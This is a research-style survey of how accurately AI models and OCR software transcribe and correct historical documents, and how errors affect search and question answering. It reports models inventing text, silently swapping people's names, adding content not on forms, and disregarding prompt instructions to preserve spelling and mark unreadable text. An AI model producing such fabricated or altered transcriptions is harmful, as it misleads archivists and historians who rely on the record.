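Medieval manuscripts are harder still. The *ICDAR 2026 Competition on Multilingual Medieval Handwriting Recognition* (2026), a contest at a conference on document analysis, supplied training pages in eight languages, from Latin to Venetian. It had three tests: one on the same eight languages, one on Occitan, a related language missing from the training pages, and one on a non-Romance language that the organizers kept secret. A baseline recognizer had a CER of 9.3% on the first test, 7.9% on Occitan and 25.9% on the secret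 language. The model card for *MEDUSA 0.1*, a newer model for medieval handwriting, reports 8.0%, 5.2% and 10.8%. However, the card lists Germanic, Celtic and Slavic languages among those the model covers, so the secret language may not have been new to it. MEDUSA also needs a person or another program to cut the page into single lines first, so its error rates exclude mistakes in layout detection.

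Models released in the past year still make many errors when transcribing medieval manuscripts. *Medieval Manuscripts*, a University of Basel benchmark with results up to 20 November 2026, uses 12 pages from a fifteenth-century German account of two pilgrimages to Jerusalem. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored best, with the equivalent of 8.8% of characters wrong. The median across 118 tests was about 30%. These scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark gives a page's folio number, which is one or two characters long, the same weight as its entire main text.

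The models transcribed marginal notes much less accurately than main text. The median CER was 19% for main text and 37% for the first note on a page. Only one page had three notes, and the CER on that page was 88% for the second note and 100% for the third.

Newer models are not clearly ahead of older ones on the Basel pages. The leaderboard gives 29 models an approximate rank of first, from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to GPT-6.2 Astra, released a year later. Twelve pages are probably too few to separate them. The images and correct answers have also been public since October 2025, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

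Training a model on similar pages can help more than choosing a newer one. In a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Johansson and Waginder trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on Swedish newspapers from 1818 to 1904. With a simple program to cut off repeated text, it reached a CER of 1.93%, 68.5% lower than an older commercial OCR engine's. The benefit doesn't necessarily carry over to other books. A Transkribus model for eighteenth-century Russian print had a CER of 2.4% on its makers' own data, but 27% when Levchenko ran it on other Russian books from that century.

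Specialized and general models can also work together. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026), a recognizer for medieval court records got 21% of words wrong. Adding a simple language model lowered the error rate to 18%, and correction by Gemini 3 Pro lowered it to 12%, although Gemini made the transcription of one case worse.

Researchers already work with text at these error rates. *CoMMA, a Large-scale Corpus of Multilingual Medieval Archives* (Clérice, Gabay and colleagues) describes machine transcriptions of more than 23,000 manuscripts in Latin and Old French, with an average CER of 9.7%. If errors were equally likely at every letter, only 54% of six-letter words would be entirely correct at that rate. Such a corpus can still show how common a construction was in Old French, but a search for one person's name would miss many occurrences.

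### Typed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship

An archive that processes a whole collection also needs to know about its worst pages, which an average can hide. Gardella and colleagues tested 18 configurations of OCR software on 175 pages, most of them typewritten, from the microfilmed papers of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The archive holds more than three million pages and is important evidence for human rights investigations. Because it is sensitive, the researchers used only programs that run on local computers, which ruled out Gemini, Claude and GPT.

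| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | Vision-language | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | Vision-language | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DocTR | Classic | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Vision-language | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
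| Tesseract | Classic | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had the lowest median character error rate of all 18 tested, at 1.72% per page. Its mean was more than six times as high because it failed badly on a minority of pages.

The two figures alone are not enough to determine how many pages failed. Suppose the model had a CER of 1.7% on 157 pages and lost 94% of the text on the other 18. The mean would be about 11.2%. It would be about the same if the model had a CER of 1.72% on 174 pages and, on the one remaining page, added text about 16 times as long as the original. An archive would have to redo 18 pages in the first case and one in the second.

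In tests on *ATHAAR* (2026), a collection of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters for a line that contained 11. The scribe had lengthened a connecting stroke, as Arabic calligraphy allows, and this caused the model to repeat itself. That one line raised the model's character error rate on its part of the collection from 18.9% to 74.3%.

Gardella and colleagues found that some transcriptions of the Uruguayan papers left out large parts of a page, at the beginning, middle or end. In others, the model began correctly and then kept repeating the same few tokens, often after a long row of dots.

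The systems rank differently by median and mean character error rate (CER). Gardella and colleagues conclude that vision-language models consistently outperform traditional OCR. By median CER, 12 of the 14 vision-language configurations beat DocTR, the best of the traditional OCR systems, but by mean CER, nine of the 14 did worse than DocTR. DocTR is still not a good choice, since it got a quarter of the words wrong on a typical page. However, its errors were spread more evenly across pages, which makes poor pages easier to anticipate. An archive using Qwen would get mostly excellent transcriptions but would have to find the pages that were badly wrong.

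Missing text and endless repetition raise the error rate, but some other failures hardly affect it. The vision-language models replaced people's names with those of different people, and one country with another, mostly where the typing was clearly legible. Each replacement was the same kind of name as the original and the sentence still read well, so nothing in the transcription looked wrong. The lists with added names, mentioned earlier, are part of the same problem.

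On a page of 2,000 characters, a CER of 1.72% allows 34 wrong characters, enough to replace four eight-letter surnames completely. A transcription could therefore match the best median score in the study and still name four accused people who do not appear in the document.

Models also commonly corrected spelling, though some did so more than others. Surya-OCR corrected less than the other vision-language models, but it often replaced hard-to-read Spanish words with English ones. DocTR did not seem to correct spelling at all, but it misread letters.

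Much of this happened despite instructions in the prompt to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text, and to mark unreadable places. As described earlier, most of the models invented words despite the last instruction.

The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so an archive can't use it to estimate what share of pages will contain a replaced name. Gardella and colleagues suggest that evaluators mark the names, dates and identifying numbers in the ground truth and score those separately. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which covers 2,165 pages of old natural-history books, already separates its scores in other ways. It reports results for nearly empty pages separately, because a model that reads full pages well may still invent text on nearly empty ones. It also has one score for exact spelling and another that ignores differences such as the long *s*.

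### Modern spellings and letters that are too old

Models often modernize old texts, but they can also make a text look older than it is. Levchenko tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books printed between 1752 and 1801 in the "Civil font", a typeface Peter the Great introduced early in the 18th century. Peter's reforms removed several letters that medieval manuscripts used. Earlier OCR programs had never processed the scans, and Levchenko kept them offline so that no model could have trained on them.

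Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest character error rate, 3.36%. Its rate rose to 9.35% when it transcribed one line at a time instead of a whole page, so context evidently helped. But it got 9.83% of the letters particular to the period wrong, about three times its overall rate.

Surprisingly, several models inserted medieval letters that printers had stopped using before any of these books were published. GPT-4o did this in 59% of the files. The models tended to insert omega in prepositions and prefixes, and the little yus in the endings of reflexive verbs.

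Claude 3.7 and Qwen 2.5, however, inserted very few archaic letters. The Claude models often did the opposite, dropping the hard sign, a silent letter, from the ends of words. Russia's 1918 spelling reform also removed these hard signs, so the result looks like modernization.

Levchenko suggests that both tendencies come from training data. Russian text online mixes medieval religious writing, pre-1918 books and modern editions that reprint old works in new spelling, and little of it is labeled by period. A model trained on this mixture can associate unusual letters with old text in general without learning which century used which letters.

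The same account fits the English results. The most likely reading for a model depends on which texts resemble the page. A fur trader's letter is much like modern English prose, where "Moose" is far more common than "Mooss". A Russian page with a few unfamiliar letters is more like other old Russian pages, including much older ones, where an omega is quite likely.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Levchenko could not inspect the models' training data, and the prompt may have contributed. The basic prompt asked the models to preserve "the original Old Russian orthography", which could equally describe medieval spelling. A longer prompt in Russian gave the period of the books and named some letters that the books do not contain. It lowered the average CER of some models by up to two percentage points.

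Obsolete letters wrongly introduced in a transcription may mislead a historian of the language more than modernized spelling does. Someone who reads "widow" in a transcription of a 1742 register may well suspect that the spelling has been modernized. But an omega in a transcription of a 1780 book looks like a detail that only a careful transcription would keep, and it would wrongly suggest that the letter survived for decades after printers had dropped it.

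### Omissions and inventions in working projects

Historians who use these tools every day also report problems. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of reading the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison with an AI model. The registers fill 12 volumes and tens of thousands of pages, and list each prisoner's name, age, legal status, alleged offence and fate.

The model read the notaries' handwriting quickly and for the most part accurately. Its errors were usually omissions, such as a note in the margin, a second offence, or the brief line recording a prisoner's death. Sanjurjo considers omissions harder to catch than inventions. Checking the transcription against the page exposes an invented detail, but nothing in the transcription shows that a line is missing. If no other record of a prisoner survives, omitting the line about their death changes what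 historians can say about their whole life.

The models did invent details when asked to write biographies of the prisoners. Whatever the prompt, the drafts tended to become stories of adversity and redemption, although the registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release.

The Basel benchmark also found much higher error rates for marginal notes than for main text. A reader who commented on Humphries's 2025 post considered Gemini the best tool available, but reported that it sometimes skipped whole lines and was only passable at transcribing marginal notes.

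Sanjurjo gives no counts, and a working project would struggle to produce them. To find out how many lines a model left out, someone has to transcribe the same pages in full, which is the work the project was trying to avoid. A benchmark starts from such a transcription, so every missing line counts as an error whether or not anyone would have noticed it. It also tests every system on the same pages, and others can repeat the test.

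Benchmarks are small, however, so rare failures may not appear in them. Humphries found no invented passages in 50 pages. But if 1% of the transcribed pages in a large collection contained one, a random sample of 50 would still include none of them about 60% of the time. At that rate, a project with 20,000 pages would have 200 pages with invented passages. Transcribing the same 50 pages ten times does not help much, because the failures may depend on features that those pages lack.

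The pages in a benchmark are also rarely a random sample. Levchenko, for example, left out images below a certain resolution because models were known to read them poorly, but an archive with old, low-resolution scans cannot leave them out.

Staff do not always use a model the way researchers do. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription* (2025) describes an informal test of three chatbots on a 1941 form that recorded tree planting in a prairie forestry project. The form was printed, with handwritten entries, and the only instruction was "Transcribe this".

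Microsoft's Copilot replaced a code number on the form with a place in Virginia, left out the tree species, and added columns for age and size. The handwritten remarks at the bottom apparently said that the ground preparation was good and the rows were straight, but Copilot transcribed them as "Good soil and everything good. Trees were very satisfactory." Claude described a crew digging holes with augers just ahead of the planters, none of which was on the form. Gemini 3 got the remarks right, as far as the tester could tell, and also got most of the rest of the form right.

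At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a strict CER of 4.3% in Humphries's test. The Nebraska post does not give the version of Claude, so the two results may be for different models. The settings also differed. Humphries used a detailed prompt and the APIs of Google and other companies, and warned that the ordinary Gemini app behaves very differently.

Two pages are too few to establish how often a chatbot invents text, and companies have since replaced all three models. But the test exposed a weakness that many small projects share, which is that the person checking a transcription may be unable to tell whether it is right. The tester read a man's name on the form as Percy Trieglaff. Claude transcribed it as "Charles Darby Jeffry", which was plainly wrong. Gemini transcribed it as "Percy Brieglaff", and the tester, who admitted to not reading handwriting well, could not say which surname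 was correct.

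## Tests of language models that correct older scanned text

Libraries have scanned millions of pages whose searchable text still comes from OCR programs that are years or decades old. Scriptorium, the newspaper portal of the cantonal library in Lausanne, has more than 7.5 million pages, and the Library of Congress has more than 16 million newspaper pages, according to Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) call the backlog "OCR debt" in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, and argue that most institutions lack the money, infrastructure and coordination to process millions of pages again. Post-correction appeals to libraries because it needs only the text they already have.

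The computing itself has become cheap. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches OCR 3 to digitize enterprise documents* reported a launch price of $2 per 1,000 pages, or $1 in batches. At the batch price, recognizing the whole Lausanne collection again would cost about $7,500. *Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization* (Machidon and Machidon, 2025) estimates a cost of under $190 per million pages for olmOCR, which a library can run itself. Neither price includes staff time, checking, or new scans where the old images are poor. Machidon and Machidon got largely unusable text from low-quality scans of a nineteenth-century Slovene newspaper.

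### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

HIPE-OCRepair, a competition for the 2026 ICDAR conference on document analysis, tested the correction of OCR text in April 2026. Its test set contained 740 passages from newspapers and books in English, French and German, printed between the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. Each passage was a paragraph, a longer chunk or a page. The teams received the OCR text with its language and, where known, its date and title, but no page images. Fonseca Cacho (2026) points out in *Rewrite, Then Veto* that the official scorer skips 150 of the German pages, so the results cover 590 passages.

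HIPE-OCRepair's organizers first revised the ground truth by hand. In an example from *Tasks & Data*, a French newspaper reports that battalions from La Manouba "ont été envoyés" (have been sent). The OCR text and the old ground truth both ran two words together as "Manoubaont", so scoring against the old ground truth would have penalized any system that separated them correctly.

OCR of the German books was too accurate for a difficult test, so the organizers added artificial errors by damaging some of the images before running the recognizer. They also removed passages with a CER above 15%, so the results are weak evidence of how well these systems repair old text with the most errors.

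The main measure is OCR-D's variant of CER, which can't exceed 100%. A second measure, the preference score, shows how consistently a system reduces errors. Each passage scores +1 if its error rate fell, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it rose, and the preference score is the average. A system that improved 90 passages out of 100 and made the other 10 worse would score 0.80.

| System | Error rate | Preference score |
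|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, run 1 | 0.50% | 0.90 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 3 | 0.71% | 0.87 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 2 | 0.90% | 0.87 |
| BLOCR | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| L3i | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |

Each team could enter up to three versions of its system, called runs. The best run lowered the error measure from 0.0226 to 0.0050, a reduction of 78%. On a page of 1,500 characters, that would leave 7 or 8 wrong characters instead of 34.

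The BnF-Mistral team came from the French national library and the company Mistral AI. BLOCR, from the British Library, prompted DeepSeek and Gemma 3 without training them. L3i, from the University of La Rochelle, trained Qwen3-14B on the competition's examples. The fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS from Morocco, prompted the smaller Qwen3-8B. It has no overall rank because it skipped one test set. No team built its system on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

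L3i's result shows that training doesn't guarantee a better corrector. L3i cut the error rate by 42% to 48% on short newspaper paragraphs, but on longer newspaper passages it left the English error rate unchanged and raised the French one from 1.84% to 1.99%. One possible reason is that L3i split long texts into 256-token pieces and corrected each separately.

Other experiments suggest that such cuts make correction worse. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, found that models corrected pieces of 50 to 100 words notably less well than pieces of 200 to 300. Correction was worst at the start of each piece, because the model did not have the text before it. Llama-3.1-70B removed 29% of the errors in the last ten words before a cut but 10% in the first ten words after it. Supplying the preceding piece as context raised the second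 figure to about 21%.

### How the winning system works

BnF-Mistral is based on Mistral Small 3, a general model with 24 billion parameters. The team trained it further on about 80 billion tokens of the library's documents from before 1900, along with broader multilingual text. They then trained it to correct OCR, using about 10,000 examples from the competition data and additional artificial examples. They made the artificial examples by inserting errors into periodicals from the eighteenth to twentieth centuries, of the same kinds and at the same rates as in the competition data, and kept only the hard ones.

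To correct a passage, the system gives the model instructions written for the passage's language. It then checks the output for invented text, missing text and overcorrection. If it flags the output, the model tries again, up to three times. This process cut the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. If the corrected text still differs from the OCR text by more than 15% of characters, the system sends the passage to a larger model.

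The fall from 42% to 6% counts the checker's objections rather than differences from the ground truth, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Retrying until the checker stops objecting also lets through any error that the checker can't detect. A more informative figure comes from the team's validation data, where all the steps after the first correction together lowered the error rate by 27%. If those steps helped as much in the final test, the trained model alone would have had an error rate of about 0.7%, and most of the improvement would have come from training.

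The 15% threshold also suits this competition because the organizers had removed passages with more than 15% of characters wrong. A correction that changed more than that had probably gone too far. In an archive with worse text, a good correction might have to change 20% of the characters.

Public models come fairly close to the winner. Fonseca Cacho trained four correctors from three such models, mostly on the competition's examples. Combining the correctors' most promising changes gave an error rate of 0.69%, and a later combination that included the newer Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.66%. Neither combination used the French library's historical text, and Fonseca Cacho found no public release of it.

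### More passages improved, but more errors in total

Zakaria-ENSIAS improved 36 more paragraphs than it harmed in a test on 100 paragraphs from French newspapers, giving it a preference score of 0.36. But HIPE-OCRepair's score table shows that the total error rate rose from 1.69% to 2.33%.

Both results are possible if the harmed paragraphs worsened much more than the others improved. For example, if each paragraph has 500 characters, a system that removed six errors from each of 68 paragraphs and added 23 to each of the other 32 would produce roughly these figures. The team's safeguard may have missed such failures, because it accepted any output between 0.35 and 2.8 times the length of the original, so a response that dropped half a paragraph would have passed.

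A library that relied only on the preference score would have replaced its text with a worse version. The average error rate has the opposite weakness, because large improvements on a few bad pages can hide small damage to many good ones.

### Overcorrection of nearly clean pages

The German books show how much depends on the quality of the original OCR text. Each row covers 30 pages.

| Damage added to the images | No correction | BnF-Mistral, run 1 | BnF-Mistral, run 2 | BLOCR | L3i |
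|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.54% | 0.29% | 0.76% | 0.58% |
| Light | 2.40% | 0.54% | 0.62% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Heavier | 5.46% | 0.82% | 1.75% | 3.38% | 4.71% |

On the cleanest pages, every entry except BnF-Mistral's second run increased the error rate, including the overall winner. The winner's increase could be chance, since there were only 30 pages, but BLOCR's is too large to be chance. BnF-Mistral's second run did much worse than its first on the most damaged pages, so a library would need to know the quality of its text before choosing between the two.

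The break-even model predicts this pattern, and general models show it more strongly. Fonseca Cacho ran four of them on the same test sets with instructions to keep historical spelling and wording. All four lowered the error rate overall, but on the cleanest German pages they raised it from 0.40% to between 0.88% and 1.48%. Qwen3-32B raised the error rate on 29 of the 30 pages and left it unchanged on the other.

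Telling a model where the errors are does not always help it correct them. In another of Fonseca Cacho's experiments, Qwen3-8B received the exact location of every error and had to supply a replacement for each. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. The model often returned the misreading unchanged or repeated it together with some of the text that followed. L3i also got worse results when its instructions marked likely errors in the text.

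Letting the model rewrite the whole passage and then undoing its bad changes worked better. Fonseca Cacho's program compares the rewrite with the OCR text and divides the differences into separate edits. A small model trained on examples of helpful and harmful edits then accepts or reverses each one. This lowered the overall error rate of all five correctors in the first test. On the cleanest German pages, it lowered Qwen3-32B's error rate from 1.19% to 0.34%, slightly below the rate without correction.

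The same filter lowered three teams' error rates when applied to the competition entries, but it raised the winner's from 0.50% to 0.65%. Most of the winner's edits were right, so most of the edits the filter reversed were right too. A safeguard that helps one corrector can therefore harm a better one, so a library would have to test the safeguard and the corrector together.

### What the competition's scores leave out

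Before scoring, the organizers convert all text to lowercase, replace punctuation and other symbols with spaces, and ignore line breaks. Their ground truth also drops the long *s* and joined letters. Under these rules, "£50" and "$50" score the same. So do "Smith (?)" and "Smith", although the question mark might be the only sign that an editor doubted the name.

Search engines also usually ignore such differences, and Ehrmann and colleagues describe the gains mainly as improvements in searchability. A good score is weaker evidence that the corrected text matches the page. Modernized spelling does lower the score, since "widow" for "widdow" still counts as an error. But every letter counts equally, and none of the competition's measures scores names separately.

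Minor scoring rules can determine whether a model appears to improve a text. Kanerva and colleagues tested language models on 200 passages from eighteenth-century English books and 200 from Finnish newspapers of 1836 to 1918. In scoring, they treated the long *s* as an ordinary *s* and the old Finnish *w* as the modern *v*. With these allowances, GPT-4o lowered the character error rate (CER) by 58.1% in English and 11.9% in Finnish. Without them, it lowered the English CER by only 34.9% and raised the Finnish CER by 10.1%.

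The corrected texts were identical in both cases. Whether GPT-4o helped with the Finnish newspapers depends on whether the reader needs the old spelling.

Correction by a language model can raise a text's character error rate (CER) while lowering its word error rate (WER). Konstantinidis and colleagues hand-transcribed 94 newspaper passages from the Lausanne collection and tested ten language models on the output of five OCR programs. When Qwen3 32B corrected text from Apple's recognizer, the CER rose from 3.66% to 4.80%, but the WER fell from 12.30% to 11.66%.

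The study attributes the worse CER to smaller models adding text instead of only repairing it. The WER could still fall because repairing one letter can fix a whole word. For example, three such repairs remove three errors of each kind, while an invented six-letter word adds one word error and at least six character errors.

### Why other studies found less benefit

Kanerva and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that reached opposite conclusions. One found that language models, including GPT-4, often made historical transcriptions worse, while the other reported that the best models removed over 60% of character errors. HIPE-OCRepair's organizers attribute such contradictions partly to differences in data, evaluation methods and ground-truth quality.

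In tests by Kanerva and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the open models, lowered the character error rate (CER) of the English passages by 38.7%. But all six open models made the Finnish text worse, and none of them officially supported Finnish. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

In the newspaper study, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the CER by an average of 44.5% across the five OCR programs, while Qwen3 32B, a weaker model, raised it by 2.4%. The older GPT-4o helped on average but made the two cleanest OCR texts slightly worse.

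The least favourable results come from Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*. They used five methods to extract text from 15 Spanish documents about the Visigothic kingdom, then had Qwen3-8B correct each version one paragraph at a time. Correction made all five versions worse overall. The character accuracy of the text from Marker, a program that analyzes layout and recognizes text together, fell from 98.70% to 82.82%. On clean scans, it fell from 99.56% to 51.66%.

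Some of the damage came from normalization. The model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", but left the misreading "vándulos" where the page had "vándalos" (Vandals). In Machidon and Machidon's work on Slovene folklore, GPT-4 similarly replaced the dialect word "storjice" (stories) with the standard "zgodbe". Both replacements mean much the same as the originals, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a change.

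Changes to single words can't explain a loss of almost half the characters. The model also wrote explanations when it should have returned only corrected text, and Gómez Rey and colleagues don't describe removing them. Removing such text can reverse the result. In tests by Kanerva and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B often added a list of its corrections. Its English output scored 53.6% worse than the uncorrected text before they removed this commentary, and 38.7% better afterwards.

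Qwen3-8B did much better on the HIPE-OCRepair test sets, where it lowered the average error rate from 2.26% to 1.84% with Fonseca Cacho's instructions. Knowing which model a correction pipeline uses is therefore of little help to a library in predicting how well the pipeline will work. The Spanish test is also narrow, since it used one small model and mostly modern books and articles about history, not historical records.

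Ground truth can contain the same kind of changes. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to correct both the page texts and the Latin passages that served as ground truth. If o1 turned a Latin word into a modern one, a faithful transcription would count as an error.

### Correcting old text or recognizing the page again

In the newspaper study, Google's recognizer had a CER of 2.90% without correction, lower than any language model achieved by correcting output from Tesseract (6.24% at best) or EasyOCR (3.41% at best). In the Spanish study, uncorrected text from Marker was also more accurate than any corrected version.

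Where a library has usable scans, running a better recognizer may remove more errors than correcting the old text, and the low price of recognition is another reason to do it. The library can also correct the new recognizer's output. The best result in the newspaper study, a CER of 1.53%, came from Google's recognizer followed by correction with Qwen3.7 Max.

Transcribing the scans again can also recover text missing from the old transcription, which post-correction cannot restore. Kanerva and colleagues excluded about a tenth of their English pages before testing, many because the OCR text and the ground truth did not correspond. In some cases, the OCR program had skipped part of the page.

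## Search, question answering and summaries built on machine text

Most people never read a transcription from end to end. They search it, ask a program that searches it for them, or read a summary. Errors that would hardly slow a reader down can spoil all of these uses, and the damage depends more on which words contain the errors than on how many characters are wrong.

### Six tasks on old newspapers

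In *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* (2020), van Strien, Beelen and colleagues ran six kinds of text analysis on 30,509 newspaper articles, including some from the *Sydney Morning Herald*. Each article had two versions, the original OCR text and one that people had corrected. They sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the versions matched, from more than 90% of characters in the best band to 70% or fewer in the worst.

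| Task | Best band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling people's names (F-score) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Labeling countries, states and cities (F-score) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Finding grammatical links between neighboring words | 82% | 57% |
| Finding grammatical links between words more than five apart | 57% | 9% |
| Articles found by keyword search, relative to the corrected text | 85% | 43% |
| Articles sorted under the matching topic | 42% | 20% |

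An F-score combines the share of names the software finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The search figures are converted from the study's own measure of lost hits.

Sentence splitting worked poorly even where the OCR was mostly correct, because one wrong character can break a sentence in two. Word vectors, which represent the meaning of each word as a list of numbers, also changed when the training text contained OCR errors.

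The name and grammar scores probably understate the damage. A program had to match the two versions word by word before comparing them, and in the worst band it matched only 30% of the words, so the most garbled words were never compared. The name scores are also lenient because the software got credit for labeling a word as a person even if the word was misspelled, so "Mary Hewitt" would count as correct.

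Lost hits matter most to historians who use hit counts as evidence. Suppose newspapers used a word equally often for a century, while their OCR improved from the worst band to the best. By these figures, the number of articles found would double, and a chart of the results would show a rise in the word's use that never happened. Van Strien and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from hit counts.

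Errors can be harder to notice in topic modeling, which groups articles by the words they share. The groups produced from poorly transcribed text still made sense to a reader, but they differed from those produced from the corrected text, and the standard quality scores for topic models did not reveal the difference.

*In-depth analysis of the impact of OCR errors on named entity recognition* (Hamdi, Linhares Pontes and colleagues, 2022) tests name recognition and the further step of entity linking, which decides which person or place in a reference database a name refers to. It uses documents with different levels and types of OCR error and concludes that such errors still considerably hinder access to documents. *Au-delà du CER et du WER* (Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper from the same group in which the F-score for name recognition fell by 30 points as the character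 error rate (CER) rose from 7% to 20%.

Linking can make a misread name harder to correct. Once software has linked Mary's burial to the wrong family's database entry, later programs may use the entry's number without rechecking the spelling.

### Why names suffer most

Jaud and colleagues report that about 80% of queries to Gallica, the French national library's digital portal, contain the name of a person, place or organization.

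Transcription software also makes more mistakes in names than in ordinary text. For *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026), Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues returned to the 175 pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship and marked all 5,209 names, dates and identifying numbers. All 18 OCR configurations had a higher error rate in these items than in the text as a whole. The table gives the share of these items that each system transcribed exactly.

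| System | All items | People | Dates | Identifiers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 85.4% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 90.7% |
| Chandra-OCR | 73.1% | 59.0% | 84.9% | 58.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 68.0% | 59.1% | 78.7% | 57.9% | 77.4% |
| DocTR | 59.0% | 53.0% | 63.6% | 70.1% | 64.5% |
| Tesseract | 49.4% | 44.3% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 65.5% |

Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had the lowest median CER of all 18 configurations, yet it lost about a third of these items, more than twice as many as the same model without reasoning. This is probably because names are unevenly spread across documents. One document in the set contains 375 marked items and another only two, so a system that fails on a few long lists of people can lose hundreds of names while transcribing a typical page almost perfectly. An archive that chose its software by median CER would have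 picked the wrong setting for finding people.

Qwen was more accurate but slower, taking 53.9 seconds a page compared with 0.57 for DocTR. At those speeds, one machine would need about five years to process the archive's three million pages with Qwen and about 20 days with DocTR.

Mariño and colleagues suggest that names and identifiers are hard partly because they have little redundancy. If a blot covers half of "widdow", the rest of the sentence helps restore it, but context doesn't reveal the spelling of a surname or the fourth digit of a file number.

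Exact matching counts even minor errors as failures. When the researchers allowed two wrong characters per item, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth, because many of its errors were missing accents or an *n* for an *ñ*. A search engine that ignores accents would still find those names. But the test checks only whether the names on the page appear in the output, so it doesn't penalize a system for adding people who are not on the page, as Gardella and colleagues saw several models do.

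### How one letter hides a page

A keyword search engine builds an index in advance, listing the pages that contain each distinct word. A search for "Hewett" retrieves the pages listed under that spelling, so it misses a page where the transcription software wrote "Hewitt", just as it would if the software had skipped the name.

Searches for ordinary words can tolerate transcription errors because those words recur. If 98% of a page's characters are correct and the errors are independent, an eight-letter word that occurs three times has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong every time, and one correct occurrence is enough to find the page. Most people appear only once in a burial register, so a single error in a name can keep a search from finding them.

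BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, adds to the problem. It gives rare words more weight than common ones because a page that contains a rare search term is more likely to be the one the user wants. Names are usually the rarest words in a query, so losing them harms the ranking most.

Jaud and colleagues measured the difference by inserting typical OCR confusions into clean text, either in names only, in the other words only, or in all words. They used 400 queries and 40,724 short encyclopedia texts, and scored the search results by nDCG@10, which rates the choice and order of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

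| Words with one wrong character | Standard keyword search | Fuzzy keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38–0.40 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.56 |
| 40% of names | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| All names | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| All other words | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| All words | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Damaging every name raised the word error rate of the texts to only 16%, but it cut the standard search score by more than half. Damaging all the words except names cut the score by a quarter, though it must have raised the error rate above 80%. An archive that chose between the two sets of texts by error rate would pick the one that is worse for searching.

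Most of this gap, however, appears only at the most extreme level of damage. With 40% of the names damaged, the standard score fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. That drop is not much larger than the spread among the starting scores, which should have been identical. The experiment also used modern texts and simulated errors, so it is better evidence for the general point about names than for any forecast about a real archive.

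The same experiment shows why name recognition scores are a poor guide to search performance. With one wrong character in every name, four recognition programs still had F-scores between 0.76 and 0.83. They could label "Hewctt" as a person's name, but the standard search engine could not find it.

Fuzzy search, which accepts words a letter or two away from the query, recovered most of the loss when each name had one error and none of it when each had five. It also returns false matches. A fuzzy search for "Hewett" will bring in Hewitt, Hewlett and Jewett, which is tolerable when searching one parish but tiresome in a national index. Fuzzy search can't help where a model has replaced one person's name with another's, so the page will be missing from searches for the right person and appear in searches for the wrong one.

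### Question answering on noisy text

A question-answering system returns a sentence instead of a list of pages. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari et al., 2025) tested how well six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, answer questions about old documents when given raw OCR text instead of a corrected version. It has about 60,000 questions in English, French and German, and language models wrote most of them from the corrected text. The main figure here is how often a response contained the expected answer word for word.

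| Language | Average CER of the raw text | Drop in expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 8–15% |
| French | 5.2% | 19–22% |
| German | 28.2% | 59–66% |

The French text had about half as many errors as the English but lost more answers, another sign that the CER is a poor predictor of how well a text will work in later uses. This may be partly because the expected French answers averaged three words and the English ones two, and a longer answer has more words that an error could affect.

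The German result is too weak to use. Native speakers who checked a sample rated the German answers 1.6 out of 5 for correctness, apparently because the supposedly corrected text was full of errors.

Some answers counted as missing were not wrong. In one German example, the model named the right man but copied a misreading of his title, "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor). In French, a score that measures similarity of meaning fell by less than 2%, which suggests that many failures were like this. But such scores also barely change when a model gives the wrong year, so the true loss is somewhere between the two measures.

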